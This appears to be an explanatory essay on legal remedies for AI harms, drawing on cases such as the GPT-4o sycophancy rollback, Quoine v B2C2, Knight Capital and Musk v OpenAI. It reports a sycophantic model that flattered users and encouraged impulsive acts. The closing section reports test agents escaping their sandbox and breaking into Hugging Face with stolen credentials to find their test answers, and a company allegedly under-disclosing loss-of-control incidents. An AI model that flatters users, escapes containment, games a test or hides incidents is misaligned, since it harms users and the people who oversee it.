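# Can legal remedies undo harm from AI that cannot be reversed?

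## What would it mean for a court to undo a harm done by AI?

A legal remedy is what a court can do for someone who has suffered a wrong or is about to suffer one. The court may cancel a deal, forbid the conduct, or make the wrongdoer pay for the loss or give up a profit. Remedies matter for artificial intelligence because much of the law leaves companies free to release a system first and answer for it later. That arrangement works best when a court can put things roughly back where they were. Whether it can depends on the harm and on who holds copies of the system.

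On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). On the night of Sunday the 27th, staff changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT's users, about 500 million a week according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, got the old model back without having to do anything.

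Suppose the same flaw had turned up in gpt-oss-120b, a model that OpenAI published in August 2025 for anyone to download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compare the two releases in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI could take back the GPT-4o update but not gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month. The company could have published a corrected version and removed the faulty one from its own page, but neither it nor a judge would have had any means of reaching the copies on other people's machines.

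Hosted and open-weight models differ in who has the weights, the numbers set by training that make up a model. A hosted model stays on the provider's computers and people use it over the internet, while anyone can download, run, copy and alter the weights of an open-weight model. A host can watch how people use the model, limit them, cut off an abuser, repair the safeguards or close the service, but it can do none of this to a downloaded copy, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Fine-tuning (a short round of extra training) on fewer than 100 examples can remove some of the protections that developers build in, according to *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). So the model a court wants to recall may no longer be the model the developer released. Open release also has benefits, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese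 open-weight model, with letting outside researchers do safety work on a system near the frontier.

AI agents, which take actions such as making purchases or running code with little supervision, raise their own legal problems. *Remedies for Robots* (Lemley and Casey, 2019) mentions an early example, a bot with a weekly budget of $100 in bitcoin. It bought Ecstasy, a Hungarian passport and a baseball cap with a hidden camera before the Swiss police seized it. Stopping the bot was easy, but getting the bitcoin back from the sellers would have been harder.

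### What there is to reverse

OpenAI's rollback reversed a deployment, but it did not help a user who had, say, left a job or broken with a relative that weekend because the chatbot encouraged it. OpenAI also kept whatever it had earned or learned from those days of traffic. A remedy may target the deployment, its effects on people, or the wrongdoer's gains, and success with one implies very little about the others. For example, a court could take every dollar a developer made from a published model while the model continued to circulate.

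The law has four main tools for these jobs, and each assumes that a particular part of the world can go back to how it was.

Damages are money that a wrongdoer pays to make up for a loss. In a dispute over careless property valuations, the UK Supreme Court described the aim as restoring the claimant "as nearly as possible" to the position it would have been in without the wrong. If a driver dents a parked car, the owner gets the price of the repair and ends up with what she had before. Damages assume that money can buy back what was lost, or a substitute the owner would accept. They also cover only the losses that the wrong caused. A lender cannot recover from a careless valuer any loss it would have suffered even with a careful valuation. Likewise, a ChatGPT user suing over quitting his job would have to show that he would not have quit anyway.

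Rescission cancels a transaction and returns each side to where it stood before. In *Salt v Stratstone*, reported by the London barristers' chambers Henderson Chambers (2015), a dealer sold a luxury car as brand new when it was not. The first judge thought it was too late to unwind the sale because the car had been registered and had lost value. He instead awarded £3,000, the difference between the car's actual value and its value as new. On appeal, a second judge ordered the dealer to take the car back and return the price, partly because the car still existed. The Court of Appeal agreed, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, holding that neither depreciation nor occasional use prevented rescission if the court could do "practical justice". Rescission assumes that what changed hands still exists and that the court can reach whoever has it.

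English courts can by statute award damages in place of rescission for a misrepresentation, but *Salt* limited this power to cases where the right to rescind still exists, according to *Rescission for Misrepresentation* (2016). A buyer who waits until the deal can no longer be unwound may therefore lose the chance of those damages as well.

Disgorgement makes a wrongdoer give up what they gained from the wrong, regardless of what the victim lost. *Restitution and Reliance* gives the example of a man who takes someone else's horse and makes money with it. The owner receives the man's profit, even if it exceeds the owner's loss. Lemley and Casey describe the aim as making the defendant "whole", meaning no better off than if he had behaved. This requires finding the gain, counting it and separating it from everything else the wrongdoer owns, which is a matter of bookkeeping in the horse example.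 When the gain is a model that learned from both lawful and unlawfully obtained data, the separation may be impossible, and some regulators and scholars have turned to model deletion, an order to destroy the model.

An injunction is a court order to do or stop doing something, enforced by penalties for contempt. A court might forbid a builder to knock down a wall that he shares with a neighbour. This remedy assumes that at least some of the harm still lies ahead and that a person within the court's reach controls it. Lemley and Casey emphasize a further difficulty with AI, which is that a machine cannot obey an order in ordinary language, so someone has to translate the order into code or training. The GPT-4o episode illustrates how hard that can be. OpenAI's early view was that several changes, each of which had looked good separately, combined to produce the sycophancy. An engineer can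 carry out an order to restore last week's version in a day, but an order to stop encouraging impulsive decisions would require a research project.

### Paying afterwards and complying beforehand

All four remedies belong mainly to ex post liability, which is legal responsibility imposed after harm has happened, usually by a court, as in a lawsuit after a car crash. Injunctions are a partial exception, since a court can sometimes grant one while the harm is only a threat. An ex ante rule, such as a speed limit, is a requirement that a person must meet before or during an activity, whether or not harm follows. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues that writing on responsible AI has concentrated on ex ante measures such as audits and impact assessments, and much less on who compensates whom after harm occurs.

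Liability should be judged by more than how well it repairs harm, because the prospect of paying also changes what people do beforehand. Economists usually treat this as one of its main purposes. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) sets out the standard argument. Let *x* be what a company spends on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident, which falls as *x* rises, and *h* the harm from an accident. Society does best when the total *x + p(x)h* is as small as possible. Under strict liability, where the company pays for any harm it causes, this total is also what the company expects to spend, so self-interest leads it to choose the level of care that is best for society.

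Suppose an AI release has a 5% chance of doing $10 million of harm, and an extra round of testing for $200,000 would cut that chance to 1%. The testing lowers the expected harm from $500,000 to $100,000. A company will buy the testing if it knows it will have to pay for the harm, since spending $200,000 saves it an expected $400,000, but will skip it if it expects to pay nothing.

Shavell's result nearly carries over to negligence, the more common rule, under which a company pays only if its care fell below the court's standard. If the court sets that standard correctly, the company meets it. But the company then no longer bears the remaining risk, so it engages in the activity too often. Under this rule, an AI developer would release each system carefully but release too many.

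This argument doesn't require that anyone can undo the harm. A driver who fears a ruinous judgment slows down even though no judgment would bring a pedestrian back to life. This is the best reason to think that liability might cope with irreversible harm. But the argument does require the payment to equal *h*, which is hard to achieve when the harm is a death or the permanent loss of a secret, and impossible when the company can't afford to pay. The threat must also fall on a person or a firm. Lemley and Casey point out that a machine responds to a penalty only if its designers have written the penalty into its calculations.

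Another difficulty is that courts rule on torts (civil wrongs such as careless injury) only after an accident. As Polisar explains in *From Individual to System Blame*, a negligence standard requires people to foresee only the dangers they could reasonably have foreseen. Once an error has come to light, repeating it brings liability, so the law in effect tolerates the first mistake. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before the April launch, and some of its expert testers had said only that the model "felt" slightly off, so a court might well have struggled to call the flaw foreseeable. Afterwards the company added such tests and said it would treat problems of model behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. This way of learning from mistakes works, if painfully, when the model is hosted. If the weights have been published, the original copies will go on making the mistake even after the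 developer has learned from it.

Earlier work on accidents already allowed for cases like this. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1983) concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while activities with significant hazards to health or the environment call for direct constraints as well as liability.

### Five situations

The table sets out how the remedies fare in the situations that come up most often with AI.

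| Situation | What a court can stop | What it can restore | What only money can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted service | The whole service, or the faulty version of it | The earlier version, for all users at once | Whatever users did or suffered while the flaw was live |
| Published weights | Further downloads from the developer and the main hosting sites | Very little; existing copies stay in use | Harm that people do with those copies, if anyone can trace it |
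| Data absorbed in training | Use of the model, by ordering its deletion | Control over the stored data, and perhaps a model retrained without it | Private facts that the model has already disclosed |
| An agent's transactions | The agent's access to accounts and tools | Money and goods that the other side still holds | Goods that buyers have resold or used up, and payments that nobody can trace |
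| Injury to people | The conduct that causes it | Health, in so far as treatment can | Death, lasting disability, lost years |

Casper and colleagues note that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has internalised it, which is why deleting the entire model is considered as a remedy. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, discusses law professor Daniel Wilf-Townsend's arguments for and against deletion. It can end a continuing harm, such as a model that keeps giving out personal information, and the court need not first put a monetary value on the harm, which is notoriously difficult in privacy cases. But he worries that it destroys a great deal of lawful value along with the unlawful part. Deletion can also only prevent future harm, because it cannot take back information that has already reached strangers.

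When someone is injured, money often substitutes for a loss that it cannot reverse. English law lets an injured person recover the financial losses from the years of life that the injury has taken away, as the UK Supreme Court confirmed in an appeal about such "lost years" claims. The award may be large and it helps the family, but it does not restore those years.

The categories in the table are less distinct than they look, because reversibility is a matter of degree and cost. Contract law has long accepted this. According to *Rescission*, a Virginia court that rescinds a contract need only restore the parties "substantially" to their earlier position. The car in *Salt* went back to the dealer older and worth less than when it left.

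Even published weights, the hardest case in the table, can be partly contained. Nobody can recall every copy, but sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where most people find models, can take a model down. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) rates this a significant barrier to casual misuse, though not to a determined person who finds a copy elsewhere. A copy is also harder to use if the model needs expensive hardware. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, estimated that running Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own machines took at least $200,000 of specialised chips, whereas the smallest versions of DeepSeek's reasoning model ran on a personal computer. People can rent the chips for much less, but a takedown probably still does more to contain a very large model than a small one.

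Activities differ in their reversal cost, which is the cost of undoing them once they are under way. Economists can include this cost in formal models of when to regulate. When it is high enough, an activity is irreversible in practice, even if part of it could in theory be undone. The cost tends to rise with time. The longer a faulty model stays available for download, the more people have copies, and the more time passes after an agent's bad trade, the more likely the goods have passed to someone who knows nothing about the trade.

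## Can a transaction or company deal be reversed after others have relied on it?

Rescinding a deal becomes harder once an outsider has relied on it, for example by buying the goods or lending money against them. Whether the law favors the outsider or the original owner depends partly on what was wrong with the deal.

### Grounds for rescission, and what bars it

A defective contract is either void, meaning the law treats it as never having existed, or voidable, meaning it binds both sides until the wronged one cancels it. The difference matters most to later buyers. A buyer under a void sale usually never becomes the owner, so the original owner can reclaim the goods even from someone who later bought them in good faith. A buyer under a voidable sale owns the goods until the seller cancels, so anyone who buys from him in good faith before then can keep them.

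Misrepresentation makes a contract voidable, as in *Salt*, where the car sold was not quite new. Mistake can make a contract void or voidable. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. If the other side merely ought to have known, the contract is voidable only if that side also behaved unconscionably. English courts seem to accept only the rule about actual knowledge. American courts will sometimes release the mistaken side because enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, even if the other side had no reason to suspect a mistake.

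The mistake must normally be about what the parties promised, and a false belief about the background is not enough. The Singapore judges illustrated this with an English case from 1871, in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats from a farmer, thinking they were old. The sale would stand if the farmer knew only that the trainer believed the oats were old, but it would fail if he knew the trainer thought he was being *promised* old oats.

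Lack of authority is the other main ground. An employee who signs a contract without authority does not bind the company, unless the company led the other side to believe the employee had authority or adopts the deal afterwards. This rule is hard to apply to software, because a program is not a legal person who can have or lack authority. Courts have tended to treat a program as a tool its owner uses to make contracts. In a 2007 English case that the Singapore judges relied on, insurers had agreed terms with the maker of a program that then issued policies by itself. The court held that such a policy bound the insurer even while the insurer did not know about it. So a company whose AI agent ignores a private spending limit will probably find it hard to get out of the resulting contract, since the seller could not have known about the limit.

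Even a party with good grounds can lose the right to cancel a deal. Someone who discovers the defect and carries on affirms the deal and can no longer cancel it. Someone who waits too long may also lose the right, particularly if the other side has since changed its position. If the goods have been resold to an honest buyer, the original seller cannot get the goods themselves back. A court will not cancel a deal if it cannot even roughly restore both sides to their original positions, as when a buyer has already burned the fuel he bought.

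Courts can overcome some of these obstacles by ordering a party who cannot return the property to pay its value or hand over what they received for it. American courts do this fairly readily, and English courts have moved in the same direction. But the owner then has a claim for money, which is worth only as much as the other side can pay.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

*Quoine* is the leading case on what happens when two trading programs make a contract that no human would have made. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. It also placed most of the standing offers to buy and sell on the exchange, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. Its chief technical officer estimated that it made about 98% of such trades. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and failed to update the program, which lost access to outside prices and stopped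 placing orders to exchange ether for bitcoin. Nobody received a warning because the alert was switched off.

Over the next six days other traders used up the remaining orders. On the night of 19 April the exchange's software, working from a nearly empty list of offers, calculated that two customers trading with borrowed ether could no longer cover their loans. It automatically closed their positions by buying ether for them at the best price available.

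The best price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran unattended. Its director, Maxime Boonen, had designed the software to use a preset price when it could not find enough real orders, because it would otherwise have stopped running. He had first chosen a very high number, then cut it to 50 bitcoin per ether and finally to 10. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin per ether.

The two programs made 13 trades. B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for 309 ether that would normally have fetched about 12 bitcoin. One of the customers, Pulsar, was able to sell 3,000 bitcoin while holding only about 13.5 because the exchange did not check whether customers could cover such sales. At 6.15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and asked for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the entries in its accounts.

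Reversing the trades was technically about as easy as a reversal can be, because the balances were entries in Quoine's own database. But it breached Quoine's agreement with its users, which said that a filled order was "irreversible". Four of the five judges held that this term bound Quoine as well as the traders.

Quoine pointed to a warning on its website that it might cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The judges said the warning was not part of the agreement, because Quoine had put it up without telling users that their agreement had changed. They added that it would not have helped Quoine anyway, because it covered cases in which the system produced a price that the customer had not intended, and B2C2's software had quoted exactly the price that Boonen had set. The judges also refused to read an unwritten power to cancel into the agreement, because that would contradict the term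 about irreversibility.

Quoine's other main argument was that the trades were void for mistake. No human had been involved in them, so the court had to decide whose knowledge counted. It chose the programmer's, because programs like these always give the same output for the same input and do only what the programmer set them to do. The court considered what the programmer knew from the writing of the program until the contract was made. It would also count if the programmer, or whoever was running the program, learned of the other side's error during that time and let the program continue in order to profit from it.

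Boonen passed this test. The trial judge had found that he chose the fallback price mainly to keep the software running and protect B2C2, and that he thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at it. He learned of the exchange's fault only afterwards. The Court of Appeal said he would have had to foresee a "perfect storm of events". It also doubted that the customers had made the relevant kind of mistake. They had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly, which made them more like the trainer who assumed that the oats were old.

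The law scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had objected to the trial judge's similar approach. They argued that a trader who does not know its program is making a contract cannot know that the other side is making a mistake, so the rule gives automated traders immunity however obvious the error. The court answered that it is enough if the programmer foresaw the type of mistake and set out to exploit it. That covers programs written to exploit mistakes, but a trader whose software profits from one by accident still keeps the gain.

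Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, would have let the reversal stand. He thought any human would have seen that something had broken, and that a court should ask what B2C2 would have thought had it known of the trades as they happened. In his view, it can be unconscionable to keep the benefit of a mistake after discovering it, even for someone who did nothing to cause it. The majority replied that both sides had chosen to trade without a last look at the terms, and a court should not add one for them. Mance's rule gives a better result in this case, but it would also leave traders less sure which of their overnight trades were final, which matters to people who use the proceeds at once.

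Before Quoine reversed the trades, B2C2's software had already sold nearly a third of the bitcoin it had received on nine other exchanges. B2C2 did not argue that these sales barred Quoine from reversing the trades, so the court did not have to decide how a reversal would have affected the later sales.

B2C2 won its case but did not get its bitcoin back. The trial judge declined to order Quoine to return the coins because their price had risen so much since 2017 that the order would have caused Quoine substantial hardship. He left damages for a later hearing. The Court of Appeal also rejected a claim that Quoine had held the coins on trust. It said the accounts were more like bank deposits, with Quoine owing each customer the balance on its books. If Quoine had become insolvent, B2C2 would therefore have been one creditor among others.

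The court based its reasoning on programs that behave the same way every time. An AI agent built on a language model may choose a price that nobody specified, so examining the programmer's intentions may not help either side. In those cases, whether anyone noticed the other side's error while the agent was running will probably matter more. This gives companies a reason not to watch their agents too closely. A court can treat deliberately choosing not to check as knowledge, but a firm whose agents make thousands of trades a night has an innocent explanation for not checking.

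### Exchanges that reserved the power to cancel

Stock exchanges had long held the power that Quoine lacked. On 6 May 2010, in what traders call the flash crash, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. In September, the two federal regulators that investigated, the SEC and the CFTC, reported that more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities had taken place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments before. Some shares sold for a penny or less and others for $100,000. After the market closed, the exchanges and the brokers' regulator agreed to cancel all of these trades.

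The exchanges decided only that evening to cancel trades at least 60% away from the earlier price. A trader who had sold at 59% below that price bore the loss. Someone who had bought at a collapsed price and sold at a normal one could have the purchase canceled while the sale stood. Later that year, the SEC approved rules that fixed the cut-offs in advance. If an error affected 20 or more stocks, the exchanges would cancel only trades at least 30% away from a reference price.

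Those rules limited what Knight Capital, a large US trading firm, could undo after its trading system malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. Knight had installed new code on seven of its eight servers and missed the last one, where an old function started running again. According to the SEC's 2013 order, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in 45 minutes while trying to fill 212 customer orders. The New York Stock Exchange cancelled trades in only six of the stocks. Knight lost more than $460 million, needed an emergency rescue from investors and merged with a rival within a year.

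The difference lies mainly in the kind of error. The trades cancelled in 2010 had absurd prices, so the people on the other side could hardly claim to have relied on them. Knight's error was to make far too many trades, mostly at ordinary prices. Cancelling them would have taken money from thousands of people who had no reason to suspect an error and had often traded again since. An AI agent that buys a hundred times too much at the market price would be in Knight's position.

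Quoine's trades would have exceeded any of these cut-offs many times over. Quoine would probably have won its case if its terms had plainly given it the power to cancel trades and it had brought that power to users' attention beforehand.

### When an individual makes the error

US law lets individuals cancel some automated transactions they entered by mistake, whether or not the other side knew of the mistake. Section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, covers errors an individual makes while dealing with another party's "electronic agent", a term broad enough to include an ordinary web shop. For example, a woman who means to order 10 chairs but types 100 can cancel if the site gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error, such as a page asking her to confirm the order. She must also tell the seller promptly, take reasonable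 steps to return the chairs, and not have used or benefited from them. The seller cannot remove this right in its terms and conditions.

The conditions allow reversal only while the purchase is easy to undo. Once the buyer has resold the chairs, or even used them at a party, she loses the right to reverse the purchase and must rely on the ordinary law of mistake.

Section 10 also protects only individuals, so neither Quoine's trading customer Pulsar nor a shop could rely on it, and it applies only to errors "made by the individual". If a man tells his AI assistant to buy 10 chairs and it orders 100, the error is arguably not his, and it is unclear whether this part of the Act helps him. It plainly does not cover a bad bargain between two AI agents.

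### Card payments and crypto transfers

Many everyday purchases are reversed without a court. A cardholder who disputes a purchase can ask his bank for a chargeback. The bank returns the money and recovers it from the shop's bank, which takes it from the shop. The shop can contest the claim, but the intermediaries have agreed in advance who bears the loss in the meantime, and the shop's bank usually bears it if the shop has closed. US law also limits a consumer's liability for unauthorised use of a credit card to $50. That protection may not help someone whose AI agent misused a card he had given it, because he authorised the agent to use the card. A chargeback returns only the payment, so a shop that has shipped the goods must get them back itself.

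A transfer on a public cryptocurrency network has no equivalent step. To recover the coins, the owner must persuade or compel whoever now controls them, and courts are willing to help. The Singapore judges discussed a 2018 Canadian case in which a company, Copytrack, meant to send an investor its own tokens but instead sent him ether worth about C$400,000. The ether had passed to third parties by the time of the judgment, and the court gave Copytrack the right to trace and recover it. That right is useful only if someone can identify the holder and a court can reach them.

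On or about 29 October 2026, hackers working for North Korea stole more than $6 billion from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. The Justice Department's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion in Cryptocurrency* (2026) quotes a Secret Service official as saying that investigators identified and froze stolen funds "within minutes". *Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that cryptocurrency platforms had frozen about $2.7 billion of a total of $6.3 billion by 12 November. By 23 November the authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return $2.9 billion, a little under half. The slow growth after the first fortnight fits the view that most of the money that could be saved had to be saved quickly.

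The rest became steadily harder to trace. Greig quotes the blockchain analysis company Elliptic, which found that the launderers created worthless tokens and traded them through automated markets, so that no money passed directly from the sending wallets to the receiving ones. The hacking group also tends to sell what it steals to professional launderers straight away.

Freezing coins does not return them either. On 23 November the Justice Department began a forfeiture action for more than $1.1 billion. In such cases a judge decides who has a legitimate claim to the funds, according to the Associated Press' *FBI says US has seized $1.2 billion worth of cryptocurrency* (2026). Binance had already announced on 12 November that it had replaced everything the hackers took, according to Law360's *FBI Seizes $1.2B In Crypto Tied To Binance Heist*. Its customers were much better protected because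 Binance could afford to replace $6 billion.

### An agent sells at a thousandth of the price

Suppose a camera shop lets an AI agent set prices and close sales. The agent offers a lens worth $2,000 for $2. A dealer buys 50 for $100 and resells them to 50 customers at $1,500 each, taking in $75,000. The customers don't know about the error and think they are getting a fair discount.

What the shop can do depends on the status of its contract with the dealer and on how far the lenses have travelled.

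| Stage | If the contract is void | If it is voidable | If it is valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dealer has paid, shop has not shipped | Shop keeps the lenses and refunds $100 | The same, once the shop cancels | Shop must deliver or pay about $100,000 in damages |
| Dealer has the lenses | Shop can reclaim them and refunds $100 | The same, if the shop cancels promptly | No claim against the dealer |
| Dealer has resold them | Shop can claim the lenses from the customers, or money from the dealer | Customers keep the lenses; shop can claim money from the dealer | No claim against the dealer |
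| Dealer is insolvent and has spent the money | Shop can still claim the lenses from the customers, if it can find them | Shop joins the dealer's other creditors | No claim against the dealer |

The contract is most likely to be void if a person at the dealer's office saw the $2 price and hurried to place the order. If the dealer's own AI agent bought the lenses, a court following *Quoine* would ask why someone built or ran that agent. The shop would have a strong case if the agent was designed to look for pricing errors, but probably not if it was designed to restock whenever the price fell below $1,200. The shop would also have to show a mistake about a term of the contract. That argument failed in *Quoine* partly because both programs had worked as intended, but the camera shop could at least argue that its agent had malfunctioned.

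The amount the shop could recover is also uncertain. A dealer who knew about the error might owe the full $100,000 value of the lenses, less the $100 he paid. A court would be more likely to limit an honest dealer's liability to the $75,000 he received, and might reduce it further if he had spent the money in good faith. In an American court, the shop could also ask to cancel the sale because the bargain was too lopsided to enforce, though the judge would want to know why the shop had let the agent sell without a minimum price.

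If the contract is valid, the shop can seek compensation only from whoever supplied the agent. Suppliers of business software usually limit their liability by contract, often to the fees the customer has paid, in which case the shop may recover only a few months' subscription.

### Unscrambling a merger

Reversing a company merger raises the same difficulty on a larger scale, because a final ruling that the deal was unlawful can take years. In the meantime the companies close duplicate offices, move staff, combine their systems and sign new customers. El Paso Natural Gas bought Pacific Northwest Pipeline in 1957. The US government sued that year because El Paso was the main out-of-state supplier of gas to California and Pacific Northwest had been trying to enter that market. The Supreme Court ruled against the merger in 1964 and ordered El Paso to give up the pipeline company "without delay".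 Disputes over who should get the business, and on what terms, brought the case back to the Court in 1967. El Paso completed the divestiture in 1974, about 17 years after the purchase.

Legal relief after a merger has often failed to restore competition. In 1969 the economist Kenneth Elzinga examined 39 cases in which the government had obtained relief, to see whether this had restored an independent competitor. In the great majority it had not done so adequately. For instance, a company might sell off only part of what it had bought, or sell it to a buyer too weak to compete.

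Congress responded in 1976 with the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. Companies planning a large merger must notify the government and wait, usually for 30 days, while officials decide whether to investigate further. The officials can then ask a court to block the merger before the companies combine. The Act preserved the power to challenge completed mergers. Economists have since modelled when review before a merger is worth its cost and when review afterward is enough.

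A late challenge to a company deal can still fail because the market has changed since the deal. In 2020 the Federal Trade Commission sued to make Meta sell Instagram and WhatsApp, which it had bought in 2012 and 2014. In November 2025 a federal judge ruled for Meta because the Commission had not shown that the company *still* held a monopoly. By then, Meta faced new competitors such as TikTok.

Meta was also the buyer in an early attempt to undo an AI acquisition. In late December 2025 it announced the purchase of Manus, a maker of AI agents that had started in China and moved to Singapore, for a reported price of more than $2 billion. In April 2026 Chinese officials who review foreign investment prohibited the purchase and told the parties to withdraw it. Four months is much shorter than El Paso's 17 years, but reversing a deal like this takes more than exchanging the shares for the cash.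 The sellers have to return the price, which may already have gone to their own investors, and the buyer has to give up code and staff that it may have started to use. An order also can't remove what the buyer's engineers have learned about the product. China's power over a company in Singapore and a buyer in California depends largely on their interests in China.

Elon Musk asked a court to undo OpenAI's reorganisation, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), and to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president. He had put $38 million into OpenAI in its early years, when it was purely a nonprofit, and he accused its leaders of breaching a charitable trust by turning it towards profit. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* put the value of the restructured company at $852 billion. Musk also wanted OpenAI and its investor Microsoft to hand over their gains to OpenAI's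 nonprofit foundation. Reports of the maximum sum range from $134 billion to $180 billion, and Ruwitch (2026) gives $150 billion.

The case went to trial in spring 2026 and depended on when Musk's three-year period to sue had begun. According to the Daily Journal, OpenAI argued that he had sued far too late, because his direct donations had ended in 2017 and the for-profit company dated from 2019. Musk answered that the breach was not complete, or at least that he had not known of it, until Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 led OpenAI to remove its limits on profits. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers left the question to the jury.

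On 18 May, the jury unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. The jury's role was advisory, but the judge accepted the verdict the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal, PBS reported. The judge was holding a hearing on possible remedies when the verdict came in, and because of the verdict she did not have to decide whether a court could take apart a company of OpenAI's size.

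Deadlines like this one protect people who have relied on a deal, here including investors who had put in billions of dollars and employees who had joined the new company. They are harder on claimants when the change comes in stages. Someone suing OpenAI in 2019 would have faced a small for-profit company with a limit on its profits, and might have struggled to show that the mission was in danger. By 2023 there was much more to complain about, but in the jury's view Musk had known enough to sue years earlier.

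## Can a company be made to give up what it gained unlawfully, including the model?

Because of the jury's verdict in Musk's case, the judge did not have to work out how much of OpenAI's wealth came from the alleged breach. A court that orders disgorgement has to do that calculation. It usually takes the wrongdoer's net profit, which is the income from the wrong minus the legitimate costs of earning it.

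A company has to give up only the profit that came from its wrong. *The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) explains that under American rules, the claimant must offer enough evidence to reasonably approximate that profit, and the profit must not be too remote from the wrong. If a company makes $4 million after costs from an app, and a stolen customer list brought in a quarter of the sales, it owes about $1 million. In US copyright cases, the copyright owner need only prove the infringer's revenue, and the infringer must then prove its costs and how much of the profit came from something else. This helps people who sue AI developers, because the developer usually has the only records of how it trained the model and what it earned.

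### What US regulators can recover

Three Supreme Court rulings since 2020 have set the limits on federal agencies' power to recover unlawful gains. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), a couple had raised almost $27 million from Chinese investors for a cancer clinic in California and spent much of it on marketing and their own salaries. A judge ordered them to give up nearly the whole sum. The Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could seek disgorgement, but only up to the net profit and generally for the benefit of victims. The judge therefore had to consider deducting costs that had some value of their own, such as the clinic's lease and medical equipment.

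*AMG Capital v. FTC* (2021) went much further against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The FTC had won about $1.27 billion from a payday lender under a statute that lets it ask courts for a "permanent injunction". The Supreme Court unanimously held that this phrase does not let courts award money. The FTC can still get money through slower procedures, for breaches of certain rules, or from a company that agrees to pay. Wilf-Townsend argues that the ruling doesn't affect orders to delete a model, because such orders are forward-looking and involve no payment. So since 2021 deletion has been one of the few ways the FTC can quickly take a gain away from a company that deceived people.

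The most recent ruling, *Sripetch v. SEC*, came on 4 June 2026. The SEC sought more than $4.1 million from a man who had run fraudulent penny-stock schemes, and he objected that it had not shown that investors lost money, according to Katten's *The Supreme Court Rejects Further Limits on SEC Disgorgement*. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for the SEC, reasoning that disgorgement takes away a wrongdoer's gains from interfering with investors' legal rights and does not compensate investors for losses, as Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Pecuniary Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* explains.

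That reasoning would suit people whose photographs were used to train a face-recognition model, since they have rarely lost any money. But the ruling concerns securities law and doesn't give the FTC the power to ask for money, which it lacks. Campbell, Nowak and colleagues note in *Narrow Supreme Court Ruling Allows SEC to Obtain Disgorgement* that the ruling leaves open several questions about the SEC's authority, including whether defendants have a right to a jury, which Justice Thomas raised in a separate opinion. If they do, disgorgement will be slower and riskier for agencies to pursue.

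### When the developer is losing money

Many AI developers spend more than they earn, so whether a court finds any net profit to take depends on which costs it deducts. Suppose a developer earns $400 million from a model in a year, and spends $150 million running it, $300 million training it and $500 million researching the next one. The company loses $550 million overall. But research on the next model is not a cost of earning this year's revenue, and if the training itself was unlawful, a court might refuse to deduct the cost of training too. Deducting only the running costs leaves a gain of $250 million, while deducting the training costs as well gives a loss of $50 million.

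A company can also gain by avoiding a cost. If it took data that it should have licensed, it saved the licence fee, and courts can treat that saving as a gain. American courts have applied this idea in trade secret cases where the secrets gave a company a head start. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld $140 million against Tata Consultancy Services for the head start it got from a rival's confidential documents. In 2023 another appeals court threw out an award of about $285 million for development costs that Syntel, a software company, had avoided, partly because the trial judge had already forbidden Syntel to use the secrets and the owner's software had kept its value.

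A head start in AI is harder to value than saved development costs. A developer that launches six months early may win customers, staff and investors who stay after its rivals have caught up. No one can observe what would have happened had it launched on time, so each side's expert has to estimate it.

Some of the gain may appear only in the company's valuation. Suppose unlawfully obtained data raises a developer's value from $10 billion to $11 billion, and the developer then sells new shares amounting to a tenth of the company. It receives $100 million more because of the data. The other $900 million belongs on paper to the founders, staff and investors, many of whom did nothing wrong and are not defendants. A court would also have to separate the effect of the data from investors' general enthusiasm for AI companies that year. A claimant will probably do better by asking for the saved expense,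 which is smaller but much easier to prove.

### California's claim to OpenAI's profits

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of experimental models when AI agents escaped the isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to the complaint that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed on 16 November. Hugging Face concluded that the agents were looking for the answers to their test. They had opened five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on its other customer-facing models and datasets. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports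 these figures and findings, along with Bonta's allegation that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents in testing, but publicly disclosed only 27.

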